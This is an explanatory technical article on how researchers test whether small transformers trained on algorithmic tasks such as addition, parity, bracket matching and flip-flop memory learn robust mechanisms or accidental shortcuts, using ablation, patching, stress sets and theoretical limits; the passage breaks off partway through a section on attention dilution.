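# Testing whether a transformer's solution to an algorithmic task is robust or accidental

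## What robustness of a mechanism means and why test accuracy does not measure it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Researchers also train small transformers, often with only one to three layers, on algorithmic tasks, whose correct output follows from an exact rule. Examples are adding two integers, checking whether a string of brackets balances, and composing permutations. These tasks are useful for studying neural networks because researchers can compute the right answer for any input and can often work out in advance which inputs are hard.

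Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the examples. The resulting computation may agree with the intended rule on every test question and still depart from it on other inputs. To check for this, researchers examine how the network arrives at its answers and what happens when they change the inputs, the network's internals or the training run.

### The parts of a transformer and the tools for studying them

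A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In arithmetic these are usually single characters, so the question 54321+77779= has twelve tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the sequence to another. Quirke and Barez (2023) point out in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* that no other component can do this. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The network uses the last vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

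A transformer doing addition usually writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit before it has written any of the columns that might carry into it. In this format, it can't use the schoolbook method, which starts from the units.

The mechanism of a trained model is the internal computation that turns its input into its output. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The faithfulness of a circuit or an explanation is how closely it matches what the model computes.

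One of the standard tools for studying mechanisms is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs), such as whether the tens column produced a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see how the output changes. Quirke and Barez studied a one-layer adder with three heads, replacing each head's output in turn with its average value. On questions that needed no carry, ablating the first or second head raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, only from 0.05 to 0.08. Ablating the third raised it to 3.7, which is good evidence that this head does the digit-by-digit adding.

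Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" input and saves an internal activation, then runs it on a "corrupted" input that differs in one respect, and during that run overwrites the activation at the same place with the saved one. If the answer moves towards the clean answer, that activation carried information on which the rest of the model acts. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure the movement with a logit difference $d$, the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. The fraction of the effect that one patch restores is then

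$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}}-d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

### Accuracy is an average over a distribution

Write $f$ for the model, $g$ for the exact rule and $D$ for a fixed probability distribution over inputs. The model's accuracy is the probability that the two agree on an input from $D$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[f(x)=g(x)].$$

A held-out test set estimates this number. The model did not train on its questions, but they normally come from the same distribution as the training data, which makes them in-distribution. Inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution.

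Suppose we sort the possible inputs into types. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of $D$ and the model gets a fraction $a_k$ of that type right, then $\mathrm{acc}_D(f)=\sum_k w_k a_k$. When $w_k$ is tiny, the value of $a_k$, which can be anything between 0 and 1, barely affects the total.

In an invented example, a model adds ten-digit numbers correctly except that it drops any carry that must pass through three or more consecutive columns whose digits sum to nine. Such a column generates no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives. In 5555 + 4445 (padded with leading zeros to ten digits), the units sum to ten, and the carry must pass through three columns of 5 + 4 to give the correct answer, 10000. The model drops that carry and writes 9990.

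If every digit is uniformly random, this happens in about 0.3% of sums. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and 10 sum to exactly nine, so the chance that a given column starts a carry and the next three columns all pass it on is 0.45 × 0.1³, or 0.00045. The starting column can be in any of seven places in a ten-column sum, which gives 7 × 0.00045 = 0.00315. (This counts a sum with two such chains twice, but only about one sum in a million has two.) The model's accuracy is therefore about 99.7%.

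A stress set is a set of test inputs chosen to make rare or difficult cases common. The same model scores 0% on a stress set where every sum contains such a carry, and 50% on one where half of the sums do.

The defective adder cannot have memorised its answers, because there are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of ten-digit strings. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) makes this kind of argument for real models. Five-digit addition has 10¹⁰ distinct questions and the paper's networks have about ten million parameters, so a highly accurate network must be computing the answer. This argument seems right, but it rules out only a lookup table. A model that drops long carries also computes its answers, using a compact rule that happens to be close to addition.

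Their work also includes a real case like the invented adder. An earlier one-layer model reached 99% accuracy but answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001, because it carried from the units into the tens but not from the tens into the hundreds. Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of the deepest class of carry cascades at about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions, so a model that failed all of them could still score 99.97%. They therefore included such cases in 60% of the training data and used two or three layers. Of their 46 models, each tested on a million questions, 29 made fewer than ten errors.

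Evidence from longer sums is harder to interpret. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested extrapolation to 20-digit additions and found that almost all failures involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. But nearly every 20-digit sum with random digits has that many carries, so the statistic alone is weak evidence that carries caused the failures. Carry chains are also only one rare source of failure, and occasional errors in recalling a stored value are another.

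Accuracy can also mislead when a model can answer correctly without information that the task is supposed to require. Habibi and colleagues trained a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. Each request referred to a column by a synonym of its real name, so the model was meant to find the real name by reading the database's list of columns. They left this list out of both training and testing, and the model still got 93.5% of table and column names right, so it must have relied on regularities in the data. When they supplied the list at test time, the share of fully correct queries fell from 72.1% to 10.4%, though some of that drop may just reflect an unfamiliar prompt format. A computation that relies on such regularities is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answer on the training distribution without following the general rule. Researchers also use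 the word for a computation that takes fewer steps than the rule suggests.

### Robust to which changes?

Accuracy averages over inputs. Robustness concerns every member of a stated set of changes, and a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies what stays the same, under which changes, and within what tolerance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a definition with all of these filled in. Let $f_G$ be the full model, and let $f_C$ be the model with only the circuit $C$ running while everything outside it stays frozen at fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust on a set of inputs $Z$, with tolerance $\delta$, if

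$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|_p\le\delta \quad\text{for every } z\in Z.$$

Here $Z$ is a continuous region, such as a union of small balls around chosen inputs, because a circuit can match the model at every tested point and still differ from it at points very close by. The definition compares the circuit with the model, not with the exact rule $g$, so a circuit can satisfy it perfectly even when the model's answers are wrong.

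Researchers apply three kinds of perturbation:

- Perturbations of the inputs: rare cases, new formats, or greater length. Correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training goes by the name of length generalization.
- Perturbations of the internals: ablation, patching, or noise in the weights or activations.
- Perturbations of the training run: a new seed (the number that fixes random choices such as initial weights and data order), or a different depth or training setting.

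Whether a model tolerates damage to its internals can depend on the inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings, then forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly. This reduced accuracy on familiar inputs by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar inputs. Across models, the effect on familiar inputs correlated only weakly with the effect on unfamiliar ones (0.24). A claim that a model tolerates internal damage should therefore specify the inputs it covers.

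For perturbations of the training run, there is a prior question of what would count as finding the same mechanism again. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect the third head of one run to match the third head of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components from different runs might correspond:

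- They perform the same function.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They emerge at a similar point in training.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
- They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott then compared nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, looking for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after roughly a thousand training steps almost regardless of seed or size, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. Whether the runs share a mechanism therefore depends on whether one compares the heads' attention and timing or their positions. Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not by itself establish how they affect the output.

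### Four claims that come apart

A researcher who calls a mechanism robust could mean any of these:

1. The output stays correct.
2. The same mechanism produces it.
3. The human description of that mechanism stays accurate.
4. Other training runs find the mechanism.

In the strict sense, a mechanism is robust if it keeps doing the same computation across a stated range of inputs or perturbations. This is the second claim, and it does not imply any of the others.

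A model's output can stay correct when some attention heads fail, because backup heads take over. The model then computes the answer differently, so a description of the original heads no longer applies, and another training run may not produce such backups. Li and colleagues suspect something like this in their bracket models, since accuracy on familiar inputs held up after the loss of every attention pattern. They did not identify the backups, so this remains a conjecture.

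A mechanism can also stay the same while its output is wrong. The training strings in those experiments fitted both a rule that checks proper nesting and a rule that only checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like ")(", where the rules disagree, one group of models followed the counting rule almost without exception and scored near 0% by the nesting rule. As far as their outputs show, these models apply a single rule consistently, but it is the wrong rule for anyone who wanted nesting. Someone who inferred from the test score that such a model checks nesting would be wrong, and another seed might have produced a model that does. Similarly, the invented adder drops long carries every time, so it is consistent but does not add correctly.

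A circuit extracted from a model can give the right answers and still misdescribe how the model works. In one much-studied language task, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested a circuit previously extracted for this task on variants of the prompt, including one where both names repeat. The circuit picked the right name more reliably than the full model. In the full model, one of the heads involved divides its attention between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, the same head concentrates on the wrong name, which the circuit then suppresses. The circuit's good score on new prompts is therefore not evidence that it works as the full model does, and here the score was a sign that it works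 differently. The same circuit also fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in work that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes as its starting point. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also warns that other prompts or extraction settings can yield different but equally valid circuits, so a description may partly reflect the researchers' choice of method.

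How well a description holds up also depends on its level of detail. When given unfamiliar strings, about a quarter of the heads of one type in the bracket models switched from attending to one class of position to attending to the opposite class. A description of what those heads do then fails, but a description of the rule the whole model follows can still hold.

Whether other runs "find" a mechanism depends on the same issue. Quirke and colleagues found the same algorithm, with one set of sub-steps in a consistent order, in all 27 of their accurate models that handle addition, but the head that performed each sub-step and the amount of redundancy differed from model to model. A solution can also recur across seeds and still be incorrect. None of the one-layer bracket models learned nesting, whatever the seed. Conversely, a solution that appears with only one seed in twenty may be flawless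 in that one model. Its rarity matters mainly to someone who wants to say what training on this task produces, rather than to someone who only wants to use the model.

A solution can therefore be accidental in two senses. It may be right on the test data only because the data contain no inputs on which it fails, or it may be one that only some training runs find. The invented adder is accidental in the first sense even if every seed produces it.

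### What a test without errors establishes

If a model's true error rate is $p$, the probability that it makes no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $n\ln(1-p)\approx-3$, and since $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$ for small $p$, $p\approx 3/n$. Any higher error rate would produce at least one error with more than 95% probability, so if the model makes no errors, $3/n$ is an upper limit on its error rate with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for $n$ above 30, to doctors reading reports of operations without complications.

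A thousand error-free sums therefore bound the error rate at about 0.3%, almost exactly the invented adder's rate. That adder would pass a test of 100 random sums 73% of the time and a test of 1,000 sums 4% of the time. If it instead dropped only carries that pass through seven or more nines, its error rate would be about one in seven million, and it would complete a million random sums without an error 87% of the time.

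A set of tests with no failures is especially weak evidence for distinguishing one small error rate from another. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a statistical analysis of safety tests, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses. After 520 tests without a failure, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall only to 77% of their previous value.

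The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and holds only for the distribution they were drawn from. A thousand near-copies of fifty sums are closer to fifty tests. Kaur treats a large enough sample and a representative sample as separate requirements, and raising $n$ does not make a sample more representative. To show that a model fails on at most 1% of long carry chains, one needs about 300 such chains without an error, and collecting them by random sampling would take about 95,000 sums. A program that constructs carry chains can supply 300 at once, but someone must first suspect that the model fails on them, and the resulting bound covers only chains as that program generates them. The bound also limits only how often the output is wrong, so two models with different mechanisms will get the same result if they agree on all of those sums.

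## What theory says about where learned solutions should break

A transformer of a given size can compute only some functions, whatever its weights are. If no setting of the weights solves a task, every trained model of that size must fail on some inputs. If some setting does solve the task, a trained model may still fail, because training can stop at other weights that fit the examples equally well. Most theoretical work concerns what transformers can represent. Results about what training finds are rarer and need stronger assumptions.

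### Shortcuts through finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. If it was in state $q_{t-1}$ and reads the symbol $\sigma_t$, it moves to

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed table. The parity automaton, which tracks whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones, has the states "even" and "odd". A 1 flips the state and a 0 keeps it. Addition from the units upwards has the same form, with the carry as the state, and so does composing permutations.

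A transformer could simulate $T$ steps of an automaton by using one layer for each step, but transformers usually have far fewer layers than input tokens. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that far fewer layers are enough. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$.

Their general method combines transitions before the state is known. Take the string 11010011. Reading one symbol at a time from "even", the automaton passes through odd, even, even, odd, odd, odd, even and odd. We can instead treat each 1 as the instruction "flip" and each 0 as "keep", and merge neighbours. The pairs 11, 01, 00 and 11 become keep, flip, keep and keep. These merge into flip and keep, which merge into flip, so the string takes "even" to "odd". This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and a string of length $T$ takes about $\log_2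 T$ rounds. The same merging works for every finite automaton, so a depth of order $\log T$ always suffices.

Many automata need even less depth. Liu and colleagues show that any "solvable" automaton breaks down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. One layer can simulate either of these, so the depth depends on the number of states but not on $T$. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects under arbitrary rearrangements is not solvable. For such automata, no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision works at all lengths unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

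A single transformer layer can compute the parity of a bit string. Attention spreads evenly over the string and averages the bits, which gives 5/8 for 11010011. The MLP converts this into a count of 5 and outputs "odd". The MLP also needs the string's length, because the same string written twice has the same average but contains ten ones, which is even. The method is exact if the MLP maps every possible count to the right answer, and in the construction by Liu and colleagues it stores those answers.

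Training data may not include every possible number of ones. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million random strings of 100 symbols, with ones and zeros equally likely. Only about one in eleven million such strings has more than 75 ones, so the training data probably contained none. If a tester raises the probability of a one to 90%, almost every string has more than 75.

For all 19 automata that Liu and colleagues tried, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on strings from the training distribution. But the parity models became less accurate as the share of ones moved away from one half, and they did worse on strings with unusual counts of ones. Their accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. The failures on unusual counts are what we would expect if the models count the ones and then look up the parity, but this evidence is indirect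 because Liu and colleagues did not work out the models' mechanism.

They also steered training towards the step-by-step solution by having the transformer write each state into a scratchpad (intermediate text that it can read back) and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. Each new state then depends only on the previous state and the current symbol. The models stayed perfectly accurate on longer strings and on strings with a different share of ones. However, the transformer has to write $T$ steps one after another.

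A shortcut can therefore be a correct algorithm and still fail when training leaves it incomplete. The counting solution relies on the count, which is not part of the automaton's state, so the training data can cover both states of the parity automaton thousands of times and still miss some counts.

### When harder training examples favour a heuristic

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining which solution training selects. The model receives a graph (a set of nodes with edges between some of them) and must predict for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them.

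Let $A$ be a graph's adjacency matrix with 1s along the diagonal. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ edges joins them. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, an attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so one layer can turn $A$ into $A^3$ and a second can turn that into $A^9$. With $L$ layers, the model can handle every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$. They also prove that for any nonnegative weights, and with enough nodes, there is a graph of diameter $3^L+1$ that the model gets wrong.

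Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but got almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains entirely right. Each chain has diameter 9, which a two-layer model should be able to handle, so the failure was not due to the architecture.

Their explanation starts by splitting the weights into two parts. One part passes information only between nodes that share neighbours and computes the powers of $A$. The other ignores how the edges are laid out and effectively predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. This is a good guess in a random graph because nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large cluster.

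Early in training, the algorithm and the heuristic both grow because both help on easy pairs. Training on disconnected graphs then weakens the heuristic, because it connects nodes in different clusters. Connected pairs more than $3^L$ edges apart strengthen it, because the algorithm cannot reach them and only the heuristic can reduce the error. If the training data contain enough of these pairs, the heuristic remains.

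This account implies an unusual remedy, removing the hardest training examples. Two-layer transformers trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9 generalised to the two-chain graphs, and including a small share of graphs beyond that limit did no harm. When Ye and colleagues also left out graphs at the limit, models failed on the larger chains.

The proof covers a much simpler network than the ones people use. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, there are no MLPs, and attention has no softmax (the usual step that makes attention weights sum to one). Ye and colleagues also assume nonnegative weights that treat all nodes alike, random graphs with independent edges, a substitute loss function, and gradients averaged over the whole distribution. In experiments, the simplified models reached their predicted limits without any constraint on the sign of the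 weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer showed the same limit of 9, but this has not been proved for ordinary transformers.

In a related result, the training data also determine which algorithm a model learns through reinforcement learning when it is rewarded only for its final answer. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, give the model two chains and a starting node, and ask for the last node in the starting node's chain. Under the same complexity assumption as above, no transformer of fixed depth can answer every such question in one step. A single-layer transformer can if it writes out intermediate nodes, either by walking straight along the chain or by wandering back and forth until it reaches the end. Both methods earn nearly full reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. For single-layer transformers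 with linear attention, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training finds the direct walk if enough questions start near the end of a chain. Without such questions, the model's behaviour barely changes from its starting point, even after exponentially long training.

### Counting with many symbols and long inputs

The parity shortcut depends on counting ones. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study a counting task in which the model receives $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $m$ and must report how often the last token occurs. The outcome depends on how $m$ compares with $d$, the length of the vector that represents each token.

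If $d\ge m$, every token can have its own coordinate. Uniform attention then produces a histogram of the input, and a small MLP reads off the relevant entry. If $d<m$, the token vectors must overlap, so each token's count is affected by the others. When $m\ge 2d$, the histogram method has an error of order $\sqrt n$ on some inputs for any choice of vectors.

Another method is to attend only to copies of the last token. Each of the $c$ copies receives a weight of $1/c$, and the MLP has to turn $1/c$ back into $c$. This is easy for small counts, since one copy gives a weight of 1 and two give 0.5, but the weights for 49 and 50 copies differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP precise enough to separate all the counts needs a width proportional to $n$, so a model of fixed size cannot use this method on inputs of unlimited length.

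They also derive a bound that applies to any number of layers. Consider an input with $N$ copies of one token followed by a query token. The answer is about $N$ if the query matches and 0 if it does not. With many tokens in few dimensions, two of the token vectors must lie close together, and a network whose output changes only gradually with its input cannot give answers $N$ apart for them. If $K$ is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, and no token vector is longer than $R$, then on some input

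$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac N2-\frac{KR}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

At realistic sizes, this bound is weaker than it looks. With $d=64$ and $m=512$, the denominator is about 0.10, so for $N=100$ the bound rules nothing out once $KR$ exceeds about 5. It therefore excludes accurate counting only by networks with small weights. Yehudai and colleagues argue that solutions with large weights are numerically unstable and practically impossible to learn, which is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

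The experiments matter more for that claim. In transformers trained from scratch, errors rose towards those of a guessing baseline as the vocabulary grew beyond $d$. Larger $d$, more layers and more heads all delayed this. Performance declined steadily, so $d=m$ seems to mark where the easy method stops being available rather than where performance suddenly collapses. Errors also grew rapidly in models trained on 50-token inputs as soon as the inputs exceeded that length.

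### Which tasks allow length generalization

Learned solutions to parity and counting fail on longer inputs, but solutions to some other tasks do not. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which will fail. They start from RASP, a programming language in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot, for example, find the middle of the input.

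The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out accidental solutions. These are shorter programs that fit the training data but fail on other inputs. Models trained to count from one number to another generalised to about twice the training length, but not when all the training sequences had the same length.

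A small change in a copying task can affect whether a transformer generalises to longer inputs. If all the symbols in a string are different, the model can copy it by finding the current symbol in the original and writing the next one. If symbols repeat, this search is ambiguous and the model has to keep track of exact positions. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers generalised when copying strings without repeated symbols but failed when symbols repeated. The transformers also generalised on sorting and on finding the most frequent symbol, but on addition and parity they did no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

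Sorting seven tasks into two groups would be modest evidence by itself, partly because Zhou and colleagues classed a task as having "no short program" when they could not write one. Their interventions are stronger evidence. They labelled the digits in addition so that the model could match up columns, and tested it on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Models that wrote the answer starting from the leading digit failed. When models started from the units digit, which makes the program much shorter, most runs succeeded after training on sums of more than 40 digits. Parity also became learnable with a suitable scratchpad.

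Addition with the leading digit written first still has a RASP-L program, though a long one. Zhou and colleagues therefore made long carries common in training, much as Quirke and colleagues did, and the models began to generalise. Hard examples helped here but did harm in the connectivity experiments, probably because the model could represent a method for long carries but could not represent one that reached beyond $3^L$ edges.

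Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict a trained model's behaviour. They do not claim that the model runs the program. Checking that would require probing the model for the program's intermediate values.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They consider a learner that, for each $n$, chooses a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and is nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity is measured by the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a single idealised transformer with restricted use of positions can perform the task at every length, then for all large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$.

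To show that particular tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language whose programs count symbols and compare the totals. C-RASP can express "more a's than b's" but not unrestricted parity. A transformer may still solve an excluded task at any one length, but *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that longer inputs will then require a larger model or larger weights. The same paper uses this to explain why transformers keep making errors on the flip-flop task, a simple test of memory.

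The guarantee applies to an idealised training procedure that real training does not follow, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation has a similar effect to their penalty on distant attention. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to growing vocabularies that relies on the same kind of idealised learner. The theorem also gives no value for "large enough", and later work proved that no algorithm can compute one for C-RASP in general.

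This second gap matters in practice, for example for parity restricted to strings with at most $2k$ a's. C-RASP can express this task by listing the allowed numbers of a's (zero, two, four, and so on up to $2k$). The theory therefore predicts length generalization, but in experiments transformers fail even at moderate values such as $k=50$. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this failure by the amount of data needed. They prove, for two fragments of C-RASP, that a sample exponential in the length of the program is enough. Checking for more than $k$ a's takes a program whose length grows only with $\log k$, so a sample polynomial in $k$ suffices. The list for restricted parity grows with $k$, so the bound is exponential in $k$.

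This fits the experiments, in which models generalised almost perfectly on "more than $k$ a's" and failed on restricted parity. But as Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge, it is an upper bound on the data needed, so it does not prove that restricted parity requires that many examples. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can now attribute a failure on an expressible task to too little data.

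### One task, many attention patterns

Even when training finds something close to a correct solution, it may not look the way a researcher expects. To continue a string such as "[" correctly, a model has to track which bracket is still open. A programmer would keep the open brackets in a stack, a list from which each closing bracket removes the last entry. A researcher might look for a transformer head that attends to the last unmatched bracket.

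Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that no such head is necessary. They analyse two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, these transformers can predict perfectly at every length only if the two brackets in a matched pair cancel out, adding nothing to the output of the second layer's attention. If a pair left a small remainder, inserting thousands of such pairs after the first "[" would add thousands of remainders. Because the network rescales the total to a fixed magnitude, the remainders would obscure the information that "[" is still open.

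Very different attention patterns satisfy this balance condition. One spreads attention evenly over the whole string and reflects none of the task's structure. When Wen and colleagues fixed attention to be even, models still reached more than 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head from 40 random initialisations. On one string, the average squared difference between the models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. All the models exceeded 97% accuracy on familiar lengths. Explaining one model's attention pattern would therefore reveal little about the others, and might not identify the algorithm even in that model. Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers can share any given weight matrix and still compute different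 functions, so inspecting a single matrix is no more reliable.

Models with different attention patterns may cancel matched pairs in the same way, so the variation does not show that training found 40 different algorithms. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to a simple form, the average difference fell to 0.24. The balance condition, which is a property of the whole computation, was more informative than the attention pattern. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models that violated this condition more strongly were less accurate. Adding a training penalty for violations improved the models' accuracy.

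### What a theorem leaves to be tested

Theory is most useful to a tester when it predicts exactly where a model will fail. The $3^L$ limit is 9 for a two-layer model, so graphs of diameter 10 are a good place to test one. The result about non-solvable automata guarantees an error at some sufficiently large length but doesn't specify that length, and Liu and colleagues' best models still scored above 99% on rearrangements of five objects at length 100.

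Within such limits, the architecture alone does not determine what a run learns. Transformers of the same design could solve the two-chain graphs of diameter 9, but whether they did depended on which random graphs they had trained on. Even with the data fixed, chance matters. Liu and colleagues reported the best of 20 runs because training was unstable. Researchers cannot use these theorems to predict which algorithm a given seed will produce. They can use the theory to list inputs on which a suspected solution would fail, such as strings with 80 ones or long chains of nodes, and then test the trained model on them.

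## Stress tests with rare and longer inputs

Much of the evidence from stress sets comes from the tasks of remembering a single bit and adding long numbers. In both, transformers that made no errors on ordinary test data varied widely in their error rates on stress sets from one training run to the next.

### How to build a stress set

The tester first finds a property that makes inputs hard, such as a long carry chain or a long gap between a piece of information and the place where the model has to use it. The tester then writes a program that generates random inputs with an adjustable rate of that property, and raises the rate. A second program computes the right answer from the exact rule, so nobody has to judge whether an output is acceptable.

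Some stress sets contain only inputs that could have occurred in training, but include the rare ones more often. A failure on such a set is an error on the training distribution. Other stress sets contain inputs that training excluded, such as longer ones. A failure there is harder to interpret because it may come from parts of the network that training never used. For example, if a model has a separate learned vector for each position and was trained only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, its vector for position 60 still has its random starting value.

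A model usually passes only if it makes no errors. An exact rule has no exceptions, and small error rates add up when a model uses the same operation many times. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is error-free only 37% of the time.

It also helps to change one property at a time, and to find another system that passes the test after the same training. If no system passes, the training data may not contain enough information to determine the right answers.

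### Flip-flop language modelling

Liu, Ash and three colleagues, who also proved the results about shortcuts to automata, built a widely used stress test in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). The task is named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" leaves the stored bit unchanged, and after "read" the model must output the stored bit. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

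Every string had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions, and started with a write and ended with a read. In training, each instruction in between had an 80% chance of being an ignore, 10% a write and 10% a read. A two-layer transformer can solve the task in principle, since one attention head is enough to look up the latest write.

Liu and colleagues built two stress sets by changing the share of ignore instructions. In the sparse set, 98% of the instructions were ignores, so the latest write was often far back. In the dense set, 10% were ignores, and the rest were split equally between reads and writes. A dense string had about 115 writes on average, compared with 26 in a training string, and all but the latest were out of date.

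The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, in training and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, in the sparse set. A standard training run used 160,000 strings with about 4.2 million reads, of which only about 70 would have followed 100 or more instructions without a write. On average, fewer than one of the 26,508 reads in the ordinary test set would have followed such a stretch, compared with about 93,000 of the 353,875 reads in the sparse set.

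The models may have had even less practice at remembering over long distances than these figures suggest, because an earlier read also shows the stored bit. A model can therefore copy the bit from the latest write or the latest read, whichever is closer. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain neither a write nor a read is about 2 in 10 billion in training and 13% in the sparse set.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, including 500 runs of a standard model with six layers and 19 million parameters. Apart from a few runs that had not trained properly, the models made no errors on the ordinary test set. That set had 26,508 reads, so by the rule of three the error rate is below about 1 in 9,000, though this bound should be somewhat higher because reads in the same string are not independent. Yet most of the models made errors on the stress sets, at rates that varied greatly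 between seeds and even between points in the same training run.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and trained for a twentieth as many steps as the transformer. It made no errors on either stress set in any of 100 runs. The training strings therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, at least for a network whose structure suits step-by-step updating.

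None of the attempts to fix the transformers reliably eliminated the errors. Setting half of the entries in the token vectors to zero at random during training reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold, and penalizing heads that spread their attention widely reduced them about tenfold. More training on ordinary strings improved results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones. Larger models were not consistently better.

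Training on an equal mixture of moderate, sparse and dense strings worked best by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues detected no errors in 6 of 25 such runs, across about 700,000 stress-test reads. But these models had trained on sparse and dense strings, so their error-free score is an ordinary held-out result. It does not show how they would perform on strings with 99.9% ignores, or on strings that are dense in the first half and sparse in the second. Testing that would require a new stress set, and a model that passed it could still fail on inputs the set omitted.

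Liu and colleagues also wrote the task as an English story in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Language models with up to 20 billion parameters became less accurate as the story grew longer. Those models date from 2023 or earlier. The experiments on small transformers are less dated because they examine what training on a given distribution produces.

### Two explanations for the errors

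Reliance on the last few dozen tokens cannot fully explain the models' errors. A model that used only those tokens would have to guess on most of the sparse set and should do well on the dense set. But the tested models were mostly right on sparse strings and also made errors on dense ones. Liu and colleagues propose two other causes.

One is diluted attention. An attention head gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

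$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

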